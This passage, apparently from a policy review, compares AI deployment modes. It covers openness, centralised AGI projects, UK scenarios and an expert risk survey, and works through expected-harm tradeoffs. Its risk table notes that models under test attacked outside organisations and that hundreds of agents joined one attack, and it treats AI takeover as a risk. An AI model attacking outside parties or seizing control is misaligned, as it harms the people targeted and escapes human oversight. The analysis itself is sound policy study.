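One of Barak's scenarios shows how restricting access could contribute to a disaster. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the US government panics and stops general release of new models, leaving the best ones to laboratories and security agencies. China gives up open models and starts a secret programme. Rumours spread about what each side has, and one eventually strikes first while it thinks it is ahead. Barak offers this as a rough illustration, and several of the steps could easily go differently.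 Still, anyone who proposes keeping advanced AI secret has to consider how rivals will react to what they can't see.

### Openness and the leader's margin for safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reached a mixed verdict on openness, well before the debate over open-weight language models. He distinguished openness about code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, each of which can vary in degree. He relied mostly on economic reasoning about incentives.

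Bostrom expects more openness to be good for society in the short term, because anyone can use shared software and ideas at little cost. Over a longer period, a rule that forces developers to share everything might discourage investment, since they couldn't charge as much for what they invent. Some would still have reasons to share, because a company can profit from giving something away if doing so makes something else it owns more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore gains from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique. The same reasoning helps explain why companies that sell chips or rent out computers support open-weight models.

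Bostrom worries most about the period when developers are close to building superintelligent AI. Openness about code and science would bring competitors closer together, so the leader might lose the race if it stopped to make its system safe. In a hypothetical case where a safety method delays a project by six months, a leader who is a year ahead can use it and still finish first, but a leader whose lead openness has cut to four months cannot. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom therefore favours partial openness, which lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

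Davidson and Hadshar make the same assumption about leads when they suggest that pooling American chips might reduce racing. They note that this assumption holds best when the winner takes everything, the competitors act rationally, and each knows how far ahead or behind it is. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals will race about as hard as they can in any case, openness reduces safety less than Bostrom feared, and a long lead improves safety less.

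Bostrom's paper mostly concerns published research and code, so it applies only indirectly to published weights. A published method helps competitors that can afford to train a model, whereas published weights also help people who could not train one. Publishing weights therefore adds a risk of misuse that his argument about competition doesn't cover. His distinction between kinds of openness is still useful, because a developer can publish its safety methods, incident reports and test results while keeping the weights private.

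### Plans for a government or international project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make one US government project safer and takes no position on whether it should exist. Drawing on interviews with experts, she recommends seven features:

1. Staff report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list agreed beforehand.
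2. Both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage needs a safety case.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can block the training of a new model.
4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
5. A geopolitics division plans for events such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
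6. A research team develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. The board sets limits on how much authority AI systems have over the project's own research.

Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC as an example for emergency reporting. American intelligence agencies have used this system since 1959 to send urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could help when a model shows a new ability overnight, but leaders might still not act on the warning.

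Most of these features would suit any company that uses powerful models internally, and her warning that a model can cause a catastrophe before release, or even during training, would also apply. The features are less convincing as protection against the project's own leaders. A board created by Congress would be harder to dismiss than one appointed by a chief executive. But Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make a project keep obeying such a board after gaining enormous power, and these features don't fully resolve that question.

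Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, in which the first AGI project becomes the government of the world without anyone planning it. The project's governing board decides whose instructions the AGI follows. The AGI quickly improves into a superintelligence, which gives the board enough of an advantage to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. The board alone would then decide whether to share power by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders.

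To reduce the danger, the note favours a project controlled by a coalition of democratic governments, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, based partly on its size. Taking size into account would keep small countries from having far more votes per person than large ones, and fixing the number would prevent a country from gaining control by rapidly creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

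The note also proposes that the governance be explicitly temporary. Its precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members agreed in advance to renegotiate its rules after some years. A temporary arrangement makes sense because nobody knows how to design a good world government, and people might do it better later with help from AI. But whoever controlled a superintelligence in the meantime might be able to refuse any new terms, whereas Intelsat's members had no way to use their satellites to impose the old rules on everyone else.

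A coalition of governments would also be harder for outsiders to stop. Forethought accepts that it would have more military power than one country and might control the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Its members would therefore share power within the project, but the project would have more power over everyone else. Forethought claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, not that such a project is the best choice overall.

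A single project that included both the US and China would remove the most dangerous race. One reply to Davidson and Hadshar argues that the case for such a project is stronger than the case for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate its own companies but not China's. Each country would probably suspect the other of using the joint project's ideas in its own secret project, and Davidson and Hadshar think the US and China are very unlikely to agree to a joint project.

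### Scenarios from the British government

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that British officials can use to test their policies. One of its six main uncertainties is distribution and access, which covers how many companies and countries develop frontier AI, how well open systems perform, and how much people pay to use them. An earlier version, the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, dealt more directly with who controls AI systems.

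More than 70 experts helped with the original scenarios in 2023. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes $2^5 = 32$ combinations. It removed the implausible ones until 13 were left, and the experts voted for the five that they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds job displacement as a sixth uncertainty and updates the evidence. Its charts show roughly this pattern for access and security:

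| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Distribution of AI | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Moderate | Strong |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Wide | Weak |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Moderate | Strong |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Narrow | Strong |
| Take-Off | Speeds up | Narrow | Weak |

Open Frontier combines wide access with harms that are hard to contain, while Take-Off combines narrow access with even more severe danger from misaligned systems. The team chose combinations that seemed coherent and changed several things at once, so neither result is evidence about the effect of access. For example, people use AI much more in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn, which could account for some of the additional harm.

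The scenarios are more useful for finding policies that work only under one arrangement. A rule that depends on a few companies filtering requests might work in Transformation Economy but fail in Open Frontier. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and assumes the British government doesn't intervene. It expects development of the most advanced models to stay concentrated, while models somewhat behind them become cheap and widely available. Officials therefore probably have to prepare for both kinds of access at once.

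### What 272 experts worry about

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks.

The experts agreed little on which risks matter most. When they each chose the three that worried them most over the next five years, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have appeared in $3/24 = 12.5\%$ of the lists, so even the top choice appeared only about twice as often as it would have by chance.

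Experts also estimated the chance that each risk in their own field would cause a catastrophe by 2030:

| Risk | With no additional safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence intervals for weapons (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap heavily, so the study doesn't show that one is more likely than the other. Of these four risks, the experts expected safeguards to help least with power centralisation. One expert argued that the companies building AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it.

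Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The percentages are also not forecasts of a coup or a pandemic, because the categories are broad. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible such as the collapse of democratic norms. Power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much more common than a seizure of power.

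The study rated risks and did not compare deployment modes. Its summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines a deployer as anyone who uses AI in a product or service, whether inside an organisation or for the public. The ratings therefore can't show whether experts would worry less about weapons, or more about power, if developers stopped publishing weights. The experts also gave developers of general-purpose models much of the responsibility for nearly every risk. A developer can act on that responsibility more easily when it hosts its model than after it has published the weights.

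### Deployment modes against four risks

No study in this group compares all the deployment modes, so the table below sets out the evidence about each one side by side. "Measured" means that observations or experiments support the statement, even if nobody knows the size of the risk. "Argued" means that the statement rests mainly on reasoning, and "unknown" means that neither empirical evidence nor reasoning settles whether the mode raises or lowers the risk.

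| Mode | Misuse | Loss of control | Correlated failure | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | **Measured:** filters and bans stop some misuse, but users return or switch | **Argued:** the provider can stop every copy it runs | **Measured:** an outage affects many customers at once | **Argued:** the provider sets the terms, and competitors limit its power |
| Restricted release | **Argued:** gives defenders time until others catch up | **Unknown** | **Argued:** fewer users depend on the model | **Argued:** selected users gain an advantage |
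| On-premise installation | **Unknown:** the developer often can't see the use | **Argued:** the customer can stop the system, but the developer may not be able to | **Argued:** outages are separate, but flaws are shared | **Argued:** customers depend less on the provider, which can also check them less |
| Open-weight release | **Measured:** users can remove safeguards, though the effect on severe harm is unclear | **Unknown** | **Measured:** related models often make the same errors | **Argued:** ends exclusive access, though computing power still matters |
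| Single-owner system | **Argued:** few people can misuse it, but little may restrain the owner | **Unknown** | **Argued:** one flaw can affect everything the owner runs | **Argued:** the owner may have abilities nobody else can match |
| Internal deployment | **Argued:** no outside users, but staff may work without the usual filters | **Measured:** models under test have attacked outside organisations | **Measured:** hundreds of agents joined one attack | **Argued:** the developer can get far ahead of the public |

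Six of the 24 entries are measured, and none of those six concerns power concentration. This doesn't make power concentration a smaller risk. Researchers can count outages and test whether a filter works, but they can't run an experiment on whether exclusive access leads to dictatorship. An analyst who considered only measured risks would leave out the main objection to restricting AI to a few actors.

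The measured entries are also uneven. Much of the evidence about misuse of hosted services comes from providers' own reports, and the attacks by internal models happened mostly in hacking tests. Four of the six measured entries describe harms far smaller than a society-wide catastrophe.

### When reducing one risk raises another

Even reliable estimates for every entry wouldn't settle which arrangement is best, because people would still have to decide how bad each outcome is. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that centralising AI cuts the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 1%, and raises the chance that a small group seizes power and keeps it from 1% to 2%. Count a misuse catastrophe as 1 unit of harm and a lasting seizure of power as $k$ units. The expected harm is

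$$0.03 + 0.01k \quad \text{without centralising, and} \quad 0.01 + 0.02k \quad \text{with it.}$$

Expected harm is the same with or without centralising when a seizure of power is twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe ($k = 2$). If the two are equally bad, centralising reduces expected harm from 0.04 to 0.03. If a seizure of power is three times as bad, centralising raises it from 0.06 to 0.07. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether centralising reduces expected harm.

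The break-even value of $k$ is the fall in the chance of misuse divided by the rise in the chance of a seizure:

$$k^* = \frac{0.03-0.01}{0.02-0.01} = 2.$$

Small changes in the estimates change the break-even value a lot. It doubles to 4 if centralising raises the chance of a seizure only to 1.5%, and falls to 1 if centralising cuts the chance of misuse only to 2%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a seizure to within half a percentage point, so a confident verdict requires a very high or very low $k$, or much larger differences between the arrangements.

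Adding AI takeover makes the result even less stable. Suppose a takeover is ten times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, and centralising lowers its probability by half a percentage point, perhaps because companies race less. That cuts expected harm by another 0.05 units, so centralising is better unless a seizure of power is more than seven times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. If centralising instead raises the probability of takeover by half a point, perhaps because China speeds up, it is worse whatever the value of $k$. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that China would speed up, but they say that centralising could raise or lower the risk of takeover.

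The value of $k$ also depends on how long the seizure lasts and whose lives count. A pandemic that kills millions may be worse than a dictatorship that falls after ten years. Someone who cares equally about present and future generations might judge a permanent dictatorship to be hundreds of times as bad as the pandemic, because it could shape the lives of everyone born afterwards. In Bostrom's analysis of openness, the verdict on long-term effects may likewise depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive today or everyone who will ever live.
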